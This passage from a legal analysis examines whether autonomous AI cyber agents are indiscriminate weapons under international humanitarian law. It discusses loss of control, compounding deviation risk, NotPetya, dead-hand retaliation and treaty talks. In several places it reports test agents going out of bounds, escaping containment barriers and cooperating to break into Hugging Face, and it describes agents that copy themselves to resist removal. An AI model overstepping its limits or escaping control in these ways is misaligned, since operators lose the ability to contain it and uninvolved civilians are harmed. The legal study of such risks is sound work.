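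International judges tried to set a margin of error for artillery in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, whose forces shelled the town of Knin in August 1995. According to the SENSE Center, an archive on the Yugoslavia tribunal, the trial judges accepted a margin of 200 metres, given the guns and the range. They treated the many shells that landed further from military targets as evidence of indiscriminate shelling. In the appeal reproduced in the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, Gotovina objected that the judges had seen no evidence for that figure. The appeal judges agreed in 2012 and overturned the convictions. The 200-metre rule tested how an army had used its guns, and nobody suggested that the guns themselves were unlawful.

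A single threshold for the civilian share of a weapon's hits would work badly for cyber agents. In the invented data centre, the same agent with the same error rate flagged mostly civilian machines when it searched the whole building, but hardly any when it searched the mapped segment. A rule banning weapons whose hits were more than half civilian would ban this agent in the first search and allow it in the second. The threshold would have to specify the setting and how rare the targets are, which would make it mostly a rule about how the agent is used.

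### The argument from loss of control

In March 2026, a group of AI policy researchers argued that operations by highly autonomous cyber agents may be inherently indiscriminate if the anticipated risk of losing control is high enough. Their argument is brief, and it needs some unstated steps to connect it to the legal tests. In full, it might run as follows:

1. A means or method of warfare is indiscriminate by nature if the attacker cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects.
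2. Operators direct a cyber agent, and limit its effects, through their instructions and their ability to intervene.
3. Instructions can fail because the targeting criteria miss a case or because flawed training leads the agent to depart from them. The ability to intervene can fail because the operator loses control.
4. In some operations, the operator can tell before launch that the risk of such a failure is high.
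5. In those operations, the operator cannot direct the agent or limit its effects, so the operation is indiscriminate by nature.

The first premise is settled law, and the incidents of July 2026 are good evidence for the third. The second is too broad, because an operator can also confine an agent by technical means that don't depend on instructions or intervention. The main difficulty is the step from the fourth premise to the fifth. A high risk that an agent will go astray means the operator might fail to direct it, but the legal test is whether the operator is unable to direct it. A pilot can still aim a bomb that misses one time in ten. At some level of risk, the operator does become unable to direct the weapon, as happened with the V-2, but neither the researchers nor the law specifies that level.

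Loss of control also does not by itself make a weapon indiscriminate. Nobody can recall a bullet, and Schmitt and Thurnher describe "fire and forget" missiles, which need no human involvement after the pilot picks the target, as commonplace. These weapons are lawful because the operator limits what they can do before firing them. An agent that stops working when it loses contact with its operator resembles a dud shell. The effects test becomes a serious problem when an agent that has lost contact can keep running, choose new targets and reach new networks.

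The researchers refer to indiscriminate operations, while most of the legal debate is about indiscriminate weapons. The Protocol and Rule 105 cover methods as well as means, and the judges in the Martić case tied their finding to the range at which the weapon was fired. These points answer a possible objection that the researchers have confused a weapon with its use. A court could similarly find that a certain agent was impossible to direct when sent into a certain kind of network for a certain length of time, without condemning every use of the agent.

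### The argument from unpredictability

The ICRC argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if it is so opaque that users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. This applies even if the operator never loses contact with the weapon. Users must be able to anticipate what a weapon will strike in order to aim it, so the ICRC equates using such a system with "blind firing". It is especially worried about systems that keep learning after launch, because they may apply force in ways the user did not foresee. It also thinks complex swarms based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate, because interactions among their members can produce behaviour that users can forecast only as probabilities.

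Gaeta reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, that weapons with a high risk of unpredictability in crucial targeting functions "could" be indiscriminate. The caution seems justified, because people can predict what something will do without understanding it or being able to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, yet they could predict its effects. Likewise, a commander might know from long experience that an agent stays within its target list without being able to explain its decisions.

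A weapon can also be indiscriminate when its effects are predictable. *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes the Orkan rocket as such a weapon. Anyone who knew the rocket's range and dispersion could have predicted that it would scatter bomblets across Zagreb, and that foreknowledge made the firing worse.

Forecasting in probabilities can't be the problem by itself, since gunners have always relied on artillery tables that give the distribution of shells around the aim point, not where the next one will land. The problem is a forecast that fails when conditions change. Shells obey the same physics in war as on the test range, so forecasts for them carry over. Bo points out that an AI system's accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may be a poor guide to how the system will perform in new circumstances. This is the most convincing basis for the ICRC's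 argument, and it applies strongly to agents built on language models, which misbehaved more in the 2026 incidents when their tasks were hard.

*Machine Learning Weapons* (2020) opposes a ban on learning weapons, which many critics propose on the grounds that people cannot exercise meaningful control over them. It argues that more human control may be unnecessary or may even reduce compliance with the law. That could be true of a system that recognises targets better than its supervisors do. But this doesn't resolve the ICRC's narrower objection, since an operator would still need some reason to believe that the system was better in the network where it was about to operate.

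### Normal use

Lawyers judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate by how it performs in normal or expected use. Occasional malfunctions, such as a missile losing guidance or a bomb failing to release, do not make a weapon indiscriminate. By this reasoning, a cyber agent that malfunctions only in very unusual conditions is defective but still lawful as a weapon.

It is harder to say what is freakish for a cyber agent. In war, an enemy can be expected to try to cut the agent's connection, feed it false instructions and leave it stuck in front of a well-defended system. A developer therefore can't excuse a deviation by saying that the agent was under pressure. The normal-use reply works for an agent whose faults are rare and odd, but it is weak for one whose faults appear whenever the target is difficult.

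### The right setting

The strongest legal reply is that the fault usually lies in where a force uses a weapon. Gaeta cites the weapons-law specialist William Boothby, who argues that even a system that tests show cannot tell civilian from military objects is not indiscriminate by nature if its makers intend it only for places and times without civilian objects. Schmitt and Thurnher give the examples of a tank formation in a remote desert and warships far from shipping routes.

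If an air-defence network had no link to anything civilian, an agent that attacked every machine it found there would be crude, but it wouldn't endanger civilian systems. So cyber agents are not all indiscriminate by nature.

The reply is conditional, however, because Schmitt and Thurnher require that the operator be able to keep the weapon out of areas with civilians, and arguably also to limit how long it runs. A drone's fuel tank provides much of this control by limiting how far and how long it can fly. A cyber agent has no comparable physical limit on its range, so something else has to confine it. If the only barrier is an instruction to stay inside the network, that instruction can fail for the same reasons as an instruction to spare hospitals.

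The operator therefore needs a barrier that works whether or not the agent cooperates. Physical isolation is the obvious one, but Stuxnet's makers designed it to cross such gaps on USB sticks, and an agent has to get into an isolated network somehow. OpenAI's barriers did not keep its test agents away from Hugging Face either. An armed force could no doubt build better barriers, but until it does, it can't rely on the setting to make the weapon lawful.

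The loss-of-control argument is strongest for an agent that is intended for networks full of civilian systems, has nothing outside its own software to confine it, and is likely to damage those systems when it deviates. Such an agent would have trouble passing either the aiming test or the effects test. For other agents, a high risk of deviation bears mainly on proportionality and precaution, which depend on the particular attack.

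### Soldiers also disobey

Human soldiers disobey orders, misread what they see and kill civilians. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 two American fighter pilots flew close past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. Yet nobody calls an infantry battalion an indiscriminate weapon, and Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law may not hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than weapons that people operate.

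*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) argues more generally that regulators should care whether an attack complies with the law, not whether a person or a machine ensured that it did. *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (Jensen, 2020) adds that states have not agreed that a human must select each target, so the law doesn't currently require it. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the many objections to autonomous weapons that rest on the weapons not being human.

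This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection from an agent, but it doesn't show that agents are good enough. Bo observes that armed forces have no proper statistics on human errors in targeting, partly because so much of it is secret, so there is no benchmark to compare an agent with. This makes it equally hard to prove that agents are worse than soldiers or that they are no worse.

Comparing agents with soldiers also mixes two parts of the law. The ban on indiscriminate weapons has never applied to soldiers, because the law controls them in other ways: they have legal duties of their own, they must refuse plainly unlawful orders, and courts can punish them. If an agent is a tool, as Gaeta believes, it should be compared with other tools. If a guided missile hit an unrelated company in one launch out of five, the unreliability of soldiers would not justify keeping it in service.

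In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher thought an autonomous weapon might escape control by malfunctioning, like a missile that loses guidance, but they dismissed the idea of weapons "taking on a life of their own" as a Hollywood invention. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in fit neither description. They had no purpose beyond passing their tests, but unlike a missile that has lost guidance, they picked a new victim and cooperated to attack it. Events since 2013 have weakened the argument's factual assumptions more than its legal reasoning.

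### How small risks add up

A cyber operation can involve a very large number of actions, such as running a command, opening a file or logging in to a machine. An agent that takes one action a minute will take 5,000 in about three and a half days. If each action independently has the same small chance, *p*, of being a deviation, the chance of at least one deviation in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

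| Chance of deviation per action | Agents | Total actions | Deviations on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 500,000 | 5 | Over 99% |
| 0.000002% | 100 | 500,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

An agent that behaves correctly in 99.99 percent of its actions has a 39 percent chance of deviating at least once in an operation of this length. Making it ten times more reliable reduces that chance to 5 percent. If the operator launches 100 of the more reliable agents, at least one deviation is almost certain. To bring the chance for all 100 down to 1 percent, the risk of deviation per action would have to be about one in 50 million.

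The per-action rates in the table are invented, but they aren't absurdly high. In AISI's hacking exercise, nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds. If each run had taken 5,000 actions, the rate would be about 0.005 percent per action, and it would be higher if the runs were shorter.

The calculation wrongly assumes that an agent's actions are independent. An agent that has decided to break into a supplier will take a series of improper steps, while one that is making easy progress may take none. The risk is concentrated in the difficult parts of the operation, so the average rate of improper steps in easy tests is a poor guide. An operator could also avoid much of the risk by ending the operation when the agent gets stuck.

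The number of actions an agent takes also affects whether it counts as indiscriminate by nature. Article 51(4) and Rule 105 contain no time limit, but the same agent could be reasonably easy to direct for an hour and very hard to direct for a month. A claim about whether an agent is indiscriminate by nature therefore means little unless it specifies how long the agent normally runs.

### Why copies fail together

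The figure of over 99 percent also assumes that the 100 agents fail independently. They probably won't if they are copies of one model, because they share the flaws of their training and usually have the same orders and target profile. If a strange file name confuses one copy, it is likely to confuse any other that encounters it. Gaeta cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who warned in 2016 that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to be present in every identical system. Scharre thought such failures might be rare, but that a whole fleet failing at once could be catastrophic.

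At the extreme, suppose that all 100 agents behave identically and meet the same conditions. There is then a 5 percent chance that all of them deviate and a 95 percent chance that none does. On average, about five agents deviate, the same as when they fail independently. But with independent failures, the operator can expect a handful of agents to deviate each time, and the chance that 15 or more do so is less than one in a thousand.

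Real agents will fall somewhere between these extremes, and communication makes them more likely to fail together. In the Hugging Face attack, most agents on the message board joined in after one confirmed a way in.

The operator's legal position depends on whether failures are independent or shared. An officer who launches 100 agents that fail independently knows that some will almost certainly deviate, and can't claim to be surprised when they do. If failures are shared, the officer can honestly say that a deviation was unlikely, but the effects test is harder to pass, because a fault that affects every agent at once leaves no working agents to contain the damage and perhaps no time to react. Past successes are also weak evidence of safety when failures are shared, since the agents may not have met the condition that triggers the fault.

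### Severity

These figures count all deviations, most of which would do little harm. An agent that opens a file outside its orders has deviated without attacking anything. Suppose that only one deviation in 100 damages a civilian system badly enough to count as an attack. The 100 independent agents in the table would then have about a 5 percent chance of causing at least one such attack, compared with a chance of over 99 percent of at least one deviation. An operator could reduce the risk further by withholding tools that can delete data or overwrite firmware until the agents reach the target.

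A tiny chance of failure can also be unacceptable if the potential harm is severe. An agent that damages a shared storage system could disable every hospital that depends on it, whereas a stray shell makes one crater. The effects test depends on whether the attacker can limit the harm. If two agents fail equally often, one that can at worst break a single server is therefore much more likely to pass than one whose worst failure has no clear upper bound.

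An agent's deviation rate does not measure how much harm its deviations cause. One agent might deviate in 39 percent of its operations, but only by reading files it should have left alone, while another might deviate in 0.1 percent by wiping the records of a region's hospitals. A commander who compared only the rates would conclude that the second agent was nearly 400 times safer.

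## Which kinds of cyber operation may be unlawful in every case

Whether a cyber agent is indiscriminate by nature depends on the network it enters, its orders and how long it runs. But some kinds of operation are hard to defend legally in any setting where a state would realistically use them. The table covers five kinds and assumes that each does enough damage to count as an attack.

| Operation | Why it is hard to limit | Where the fault lies | Verdict |
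|---|---|---|---|
| Code that copies itself across open networks and does damage wherever it lands | Nobody knows where it will go or can call it back | Design | Unlawful in every case |
| An open-ended order, such as "disrupt the enemy's logistics" | The agent chooses the targets | Use | Unlawful if the agent may attack its own choices in networks with civilian users |
| Automatic retaliation by an agent cut off from its state | Nobody can check the trigger or cancel the attack | Both | Unlawful against civilian infrastructure; very hard to justify against anything else |
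| Automatic counter-attack on the apparent source of an intrusion | The source is often a hijacked civilian machine | Mostly use | Rarely lawful on the open internet, but not unlawful by nature |
| A bounded attack on a mapped, isolated military network | The network itself limits the harm | Neither | Lawful in principle |

### Code that spreads without conditions

NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017, is the standard example of uncontrolled spread. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses in Ukraine used to file taxes, and sent out the malware as a software update. It encrypted the records that Windows needs to start up and find files. It also displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to recover the data. The malware then used stolen passwords and flaws in Windows to reach other machines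 on the same network. Many foreign companies had linked their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere, so it soon spread beyond Ukraine.

In February 2018 the White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate" and put the damage at billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas. A 2020 US indictment of six Russian officers alleged that three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion: a drug manufacturer, a FedEx subsidiary and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. The hospital group lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. NotPetya also spread too fast for a human supervisor to intervene in time. At another victim, the drug company Merck, it infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total, according to a New Jersey appeals court's 2023 ruling on the company's insurance claim.

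Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict in 2017, so IHL could apply, though no court has tested NotPetya against it. NotPetya's main fault was that it was designed to do its damage almost anywhere it could run. Stuxnet also spread widely, but it sabotaged only machines that matched its narrow profile. The security company ESET found that the NotPetya attackers' back door in M.E.Doc collected each company's Ukrainian registration number, which would have let them pick out particular organisations.

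Lawyers judge a weapon by its expected use, and the attackers released this one into the connected networks of ordinary companies. That weighs against the defence that the same code would be lawful inside an isolated military network, even though one lawful use is enough on the most permissive reading of the law.

A better defence of NotPetya is that much of the harm it caused may not count as an "attack". The shipping company Maersk recovered by reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Most Tallinn Manual experts hold that a machine has not suffered damage if reinstalling its software makes it work again. A state that shares this view could call NotPetya reckless and still deny that it broke the ban on indiscriminate weapons. That is a good reason to prefer the French view, under which loss of function is enough for an operation to count as an attack.

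An agent that can copy itself could be harder to stop than NotPetya. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) contrast such an agent with a rogue drone, whose fuel and ammunition limit the damage it can do. An agent could spread copies across many countries, or split its model between machines and replace any part that defenders removed. Defenders could never be certain that they had found every copy. Dubber and Lazar concede that slow connections would make a split model hard to run, but they expect well-resourced states to overcome this within a few years of 2025.

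An agent might choose its hosts more carefully than a worm does. But if only its instructions restrict that choice, it can fail in all the ways that agents failed in 2026, and each copy can fail where its operator can't reach it. Such an agent belongs in the same class as NotPetya. An agent falls outside that class if every copy carries a fixed check on where it may do damage and an expiry date that the agent can't change.

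### Viasat

Russia's 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network also harmed civilians abroad, but for a different reason. The attackers got into the network's management system and sent destructive commands to customers' modems. According to Viasat, this cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. A German manufacturer lost remote access to 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating power. Ukraine's military used the service, and the US government said Russia aimed to disrupt Ukrainian command and control.

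The tool itself was not indiscriminate, because it did not spread on its own and the attackers decided which modems received the commands. Any fault was in how they used it.

Whether Russia broke the law depends partly on what counts as the target. If the target was the satellite network as a whole, the harm to customers in Germany was incidental, and Russia had to weigh it against the advantage of disrupting Ukrainian command. If each modem was a separate target, Russia attacked tens of thousands of civilian objects directly. The second description fits better, because the attackers disabled the modems and left the satellite alone. It is not publicly known whether they could have disabled only the modems in Ukraine. But a company normally knows which country its customers are in, and attackers inside its management system should at least have looked for that information.

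An agent could improve on this by checking every modem before sending a command, which would take a human team far too long. But it would make these checks only if someone had told it that a modem in Germany was off limits.

### An open-ended order

A general can lawfully tell a staff to "disrupt the enemy's logistics". Staff officers turn the order into a list of depots, rail junctions and computer systems, and lawyers check the list. If an agent receives the same order along with permission to act, nobody does that work before the attack begins. The hauliers, ports and fuel wholesalers that supply an army usually also supply civilians, including hospitals and supermarkets.

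Dubber and Lazar give an example of how much such an order leaves the agent to decide. A government tells an agent to "disrupt elections in country X". The agent breaks into the electoral commission's network and works out which servers hold the voter rolls. It learns from stolen documents that the commission prints the rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and their backups the day before printing. The agent chose the servers, the method and the date itself. An electoral commission would almost never be a lawful target, but the agent could plan an attack on a port in the same way.

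An order like this breaks the rule against attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, even if the agent happens to hit only army depots. The fault is in the order, not necessarily in the agent. The operator can correct the order by having the agent propose targets and wait for approval, or by confining the agent to a network where everything is military.

No sharp line separates an open-ended order from a target profile. "Servers running the army's fuel-distribution software" is a profile, because a lawyer can say in advance what it covers. "Systems important to the army's fuel supply" is much closer to a forbidden open-ended order, because it could cover a civilian refinery, a bank or a weather service, depending on how the agent reasons.

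### Retaliation by an agent cut off from its state

During the Cold War, strategists discussed a "dead hand", a system that would launch nuclear missiles if an enemy strike killed the country's leaders. The Soviet version, Perimeter, by most accounts left the final step to officers in a bunker. Dubber and Lazar think states may build a cyber equivalent, an agent that retaliates without human input if its government is destroyed or cut off from the internet. They expect it to appeal especially to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. To deter an enemy, the agent would have to threaten something the enemy can't bear to lose, and they expect military agents to target electricity, fuel and water.

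That choice of target alone makes most versions unlawful. Some power stations are military objectives, but an agent that shuts down a country's water supply to punish its government is attacking civilian objects, which would be just as unlawful if a person did it. Additional Protocol I also forbids reprisals against civilians and civilian objects. The United Kingdom attached a reservation to this ban, and the United States does not accept the ban as customary law. But both would require a decision at the highest level of government before any reprisal, and a dead hand is meant to act when nobody at that level can decide. A government that had decided in advance could not have known which violation it was answering or whether a warning would have stopped that violation.

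A dead hand that attacked only missile-control networks would be easier to justify, but it would still have two serious problems. Its target list could be years out of date, and whether a target is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack. Its trigger could also go off by mistake, because a damaged undersea cable or a long power cut can look much like the loss of a government. If the chance of a false alarm were only 0.1 percent a month, and each month were independent, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 11 percent. A false alarm in peacetime could start a war, and the agent's own government might be unable to call off the attack.

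A short-lived version might be lawful. If a navy expected the enemy to jam its communications for six hours, it could authorise an agent to disable a list of verified air-defence servers during that time. But this would be a delayed attack that people had already planned and approved.

### Automatic counter-attack

Defenders may also want an agent that strikes back at the source of an intrusion, mainly because an attack can spread through a network in seconds. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, described a National Security Agency programme called MonsterMind that would automatically detect and block attacks and could also strike back. He warned that attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries, so the system might hit a hospital in a country that had nothing to do with the attack.

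The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example of this problem, because OpenAI's agents attacked from an uninvolved Modal customer's test system. If Hugging Face had used an agent that disabled the source of any intrusion, it could have wrecked that customer's system and left OpenAI's agents free to find another. An enemy who knew about such a defence could deliberately attack through a clinic's server so that the defender would destroy the clinic's records.

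A hijacked civilian server can still become a military objective while the enemy uses it to attack a military network, because it may be contributing effectively to military action. The proportionality rule then requires the defender to consider what else runs on the server. An automatic system has almost no time to find out, and it can learn very little from the traffic's source address.

Warships have long carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and few lawyers object. The ICRC notes that militaries mostly use such systems against targets that are military by nature and in places without civilians, and that a person usually supervises them. The guns also fire at the missile itself, and a cyber agent does something comparable when it deletes the enemy's code from its own side's network or drops the hostile connection. These responses are just as fast as a counter-attack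 and leave other people's machines alone, so a defender will rarely have a good argument for counter-attacking automatically. Automatic counter-attack could be lawful inside a closed military network, so it isn't unlawful by nature.

### A bounded attack on an isolated network

The easiest operation to defend is an attack on a mapped military network with no connection to civilian systems, by an agent that can't leave the network and stops after a set time. The agent may still disable the wrong server, but that server will also be military. But the operator has to be right that the network is isolated. An air-defence network may share radar data with civilian air traffic control, and losing that data could endanger passengers even though the agent touched only military machines.

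### The landmine precedent

The ICRC wants a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose functioning and effects users can't understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the area and duration of use and the number of strikes, and it would keep them away from civilians. Users would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

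Landmines are its main precedent. A mine goes off when something touches it or comes near, with no further human decision, so the ICRC regards it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. States began regulating sea mines in 1907, with a treaty that requires a floating mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. A 1980 treaty restricted landmines, and states tightened it in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines stay active. Most states decided that this was not enough, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines altogether, though anti-vehicle mines remain legal.

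The 1907 rule transfers well to cyber agents. It requires weapons to be designed so that they become harmless when users lose control of them. For an agent, the equivalent would be a time limit that it can't extend and that applies to every copy. The total ban of 1997 is a weaker precedent, because its supporters had decades of evidence of civilian injuries and could describe the banned object precisely. It also did not bind the countries that stayed out, including the United States, Russia and China. Five European states have recently withdrawn because they fear Russia.

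The ICRC does not want to wait for similar evidence. It argues that the most successful bans came before armies had used the weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995. But its proposed ban is very broad. It cites weapons that incorporate machine learning as an example of those likely to be unpredictable, so the ban could cover an agent built on a language model even in the isolated network, where the agent's mistakes would hardly affect civilians.

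Dubber and Lazar doubt that any ban on military cyber agents would work. Agents are cheap, and a state can easily deny using them. A state also can't show inspectors its hacking tools, because the flaws those tools exploit would then be fixed and the tools would be useless. Code leaks, and criminals would ignore a treaty. Dubber and Lazar would instead try to keep agents from spreading to reckless users, develop defences against them and give essential services manual backups. Their objections are strong against a ban on possession but weaker against a ban on certain uses. The rule against attacking hospitals has no inspectors either, yet it still influences what armed forces train for and which orders their lawyers will approve.

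### The UN draft and whether it covers software

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts specific weapons through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft of July 2026. One paragraph would ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack the user can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Others would require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and varied conditions. An earlier draft would have restricted these weapons to targets that are military by nature, but the group removed that limit.

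More than 70 states supported the text as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a project that monitors state positions. The group adopted its final report on 4 September. Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, calls the adopted version heavily watered down (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

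The adopted definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems would leave out most cyber agents. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition. It covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can find and strike a target without human intervention, but only where this "results in loss of life". Wiping a city's land registry kills nobody, so an agent that did this would fall outside the definition. An agent that cuts power to a hospital might cause a death, but states could still argue about whether software is a "weapon" and whether the death resulted from engaging the target.

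Sari worries that the definition is too broad in another respect, because it might include any part of a network that could help find a target. An agent that steals radar data and passes it to an autonomous missile battery might then count as part of a lethal weapon, while an agent that disables a thousand civilian servers by itself would not.

The ICRC's own definition does not require death, but it also fits software poorly. It describes weapons that apply force when their sensors detect things like heat, movement or electromagnetic signals. One could say that an agent senses when it reads a server's files and applies force when it deletes them, but the ICRC plainly had machines such as mines and drones in mind.

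### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's review conference in Geneva was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations, and Løvold reports that a clear majority at first backed a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and in the early hours of Saturday 21 November the delegates replaced it with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

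ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that nations agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The agreement does not change what a state may lawfully do with a cyber agent today.

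### Is existing law enough?

IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reported during the conference that the United States opposed binding rules and preferred voluntary guidelines. The US has argued in these talks for years that IHL already covers autonomous weapons and that autonomy can make attacks more precise, so a hasty ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia has also long argued that existing law is sufficient. Draft wording in Geneva reflected this view, with a new agreement that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

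These states are largely right about the worst operations. Existing law already forbids releasing something like NotPetya, at least if doing so counts as an attack, and it forbids aiming a dead hand at a country's water supply. Even the ICRC says its recommendations are based on existing rules and that rigorous legal reviews should already impose many of the limits it wants.

The argument is much weaker where states disagree about what existing law requires. They have not agreed how often an agent may hit the wrong target, whether a two-day outage is an attack, or whether data is an object. A state that says the law is sufficient should be able to answer them, but most have not done so publicly. The Geneva talks would not settle these questions if the final agreement covered only lethal weapons.

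The AI policy researchers who made the loss-of-control argument in March 2026 make a more modest proposal. They want states to affirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure, civilian targets and nuclear command systems apply to highly autonomous cyber agents. States would also require senior officials to approve high-risk operations based on a written risk assessment. The proposal would cover software explicitly, and a group of willing states could adopt it without Russia's consent.

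Such a pledge would have to be more precise than the norm it builds on. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should not conduct cyber activity, contrary to their legal obligations, that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". That norm is voluntary, and the group meant it mainly for peacetime. In war, a power station that supplies an air base can be a lawful target, so many armed forces would refuse to rule out attacking it. The word "intentionally" also leaves a gap, because a state whose agent strayed into a water company's network could truthfully say it never meant to damage anything. A useful pledge would also commit states not to launch agents they can't keep out of such networks.

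## Legal review and testing before an agent is fielded

A pledge to keep agents out of certain networks is of little use unless the state checks, before launch, whether its agent will stay out. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a check of this kind. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This legal review can lead the state to reject the weapon or to limit where and how its forces use it.

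### Whom Article 36 binds

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. Those that do mostly keep the results secret, so outsiders can rarely tell a rigorous review from a token one. No international body checks the reviews. Some states proposed creating one while negotiating the Protocol, but the idea won little support (Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, Lieber Institute, 2025).

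The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, though both review new weapons. The US does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. Buchan thinks both still have a narrower legal duty to do so. The Geneva Conventions oblige every state to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL, and a state can hardly do that if it sends weapons into battle without checking them. This duty would apply just before a weapon enters service, rather than from the start of research, and reviewers would only have to consider IHL. The argument seems sound, and it leaves the US free to choose its own procedure.

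### When an agent counts as a weapon

Lawyers generally define a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, so the dispute over which cyber operations are attacks also affects which agents need legal review. If an agent takes servers offline for two days, a state that treats lost function as damage has to review it, while a state that insists on physical damage may decide that no review is required.

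Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which Buchan takes to include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as software that suggests targets to human officers. An agent that only maps an air-defence network and lists the servers worth disabling could therefore need a review. It might not need one in the US, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

Some lawyers argue that a cyber tool is never a weapon or a means of warfare, because it only sends instructions and the target's own machine does the damage. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland's chapter in the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga is still the most detailed guide to reviewing cyber agents. They leave this dispute open but propose a full review for any agent "designed or expected" to cause damage or harm in armed conflict. The word "expected" would cover a spying agent that breaks a hospital's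 storage controller, if tests had shown that it often damages equipment.

A state must also review an agent whose underlying model was built by a private company for civilian customers. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, 2025) argues that a state should review civilian software when it acquires the software for use in conflict. The state must do its own review even if an ally has already reviewed the same software.

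### Normal or expected use

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. The committee that negotiated Article 36 accepted that states need not foresee every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

A missile's design specifications and training manuals describe its normal use. Cyber tools, by contrast, tend to be built for a single operation. Tattersall and Copeland point out that this makes the review narrower and quicker, since reviewers only have to consider one task against one kind of target. A general-purpose agent that can attack almost any network loses this advantage, because its normal use includes operating in every network its operator plans to send it into, and dealing with enemy interference there.

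An agent may also write its own attack code during the operation, so reviewers can't know beforehand how it will cause damage. Tattersall and Copeland think reviewers can still assess such an agent if they can predict its effects. If they can't predict or limit its effects, the state would probably have to restrict or reject it.

### The nine parts of a review

Tattersall and Copeland divide a review into nine parts. The table applies each to the agent that is supposed to disable an air-defence network.

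| Part | What reviewers would examine |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and performance | How the agent gets in, spreads, picks machines and disables them; what its operator can override |
| 2. Normal or expected use | Which networks it will enter, for how long and with what tools |
| 3. Whether it needs a review | Whether it is a new weapon, means or method, and which components matter |
| 4. Specific bans | No treaty bans cyber agents, though the rules on booby traps might cover some |
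| 5. General rules | Whether the agent is indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or severely damages the environment; also proportionality and precautions, if it makes those decisions |
| 6. Other international law | Whether it may pass through neutral countries' networks; what code it leaves behind; human rights |
| 7. Public interest and conscience | Whether it offends basic principles of humanity, or future law is likely to ban it |
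| 8. Domestic law | Whether national law lets the armed forces have it |
| 9. Conclusion | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal |

A cyber agent differs most from a rifle in Part 5. Reviewers of a rifle assume that a soldier will aim it lawfully, so they examine only the rifle. Nobody aims an agent at each server, so Tattersall and Copeland drop that assumption and add a "use" review, which tests whether the agent can make the targeting decisions its operator has left to it.

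The state then has to turn legal standards into measurable ones. Tattersall and Copeland give the example of requiring 98 to 99 percent certainty that an object is a military objective. They also cite a 2005 US study that put typical reliability of conventional munitions at 95 to 99 percent. Neither figure is a good benchmark for an agent, because a target profile's accuracy varies with the network, and an agent that fails may attack somebody else, whereas a failed munition often just doesn't explode.

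### American practice and the 2026 order

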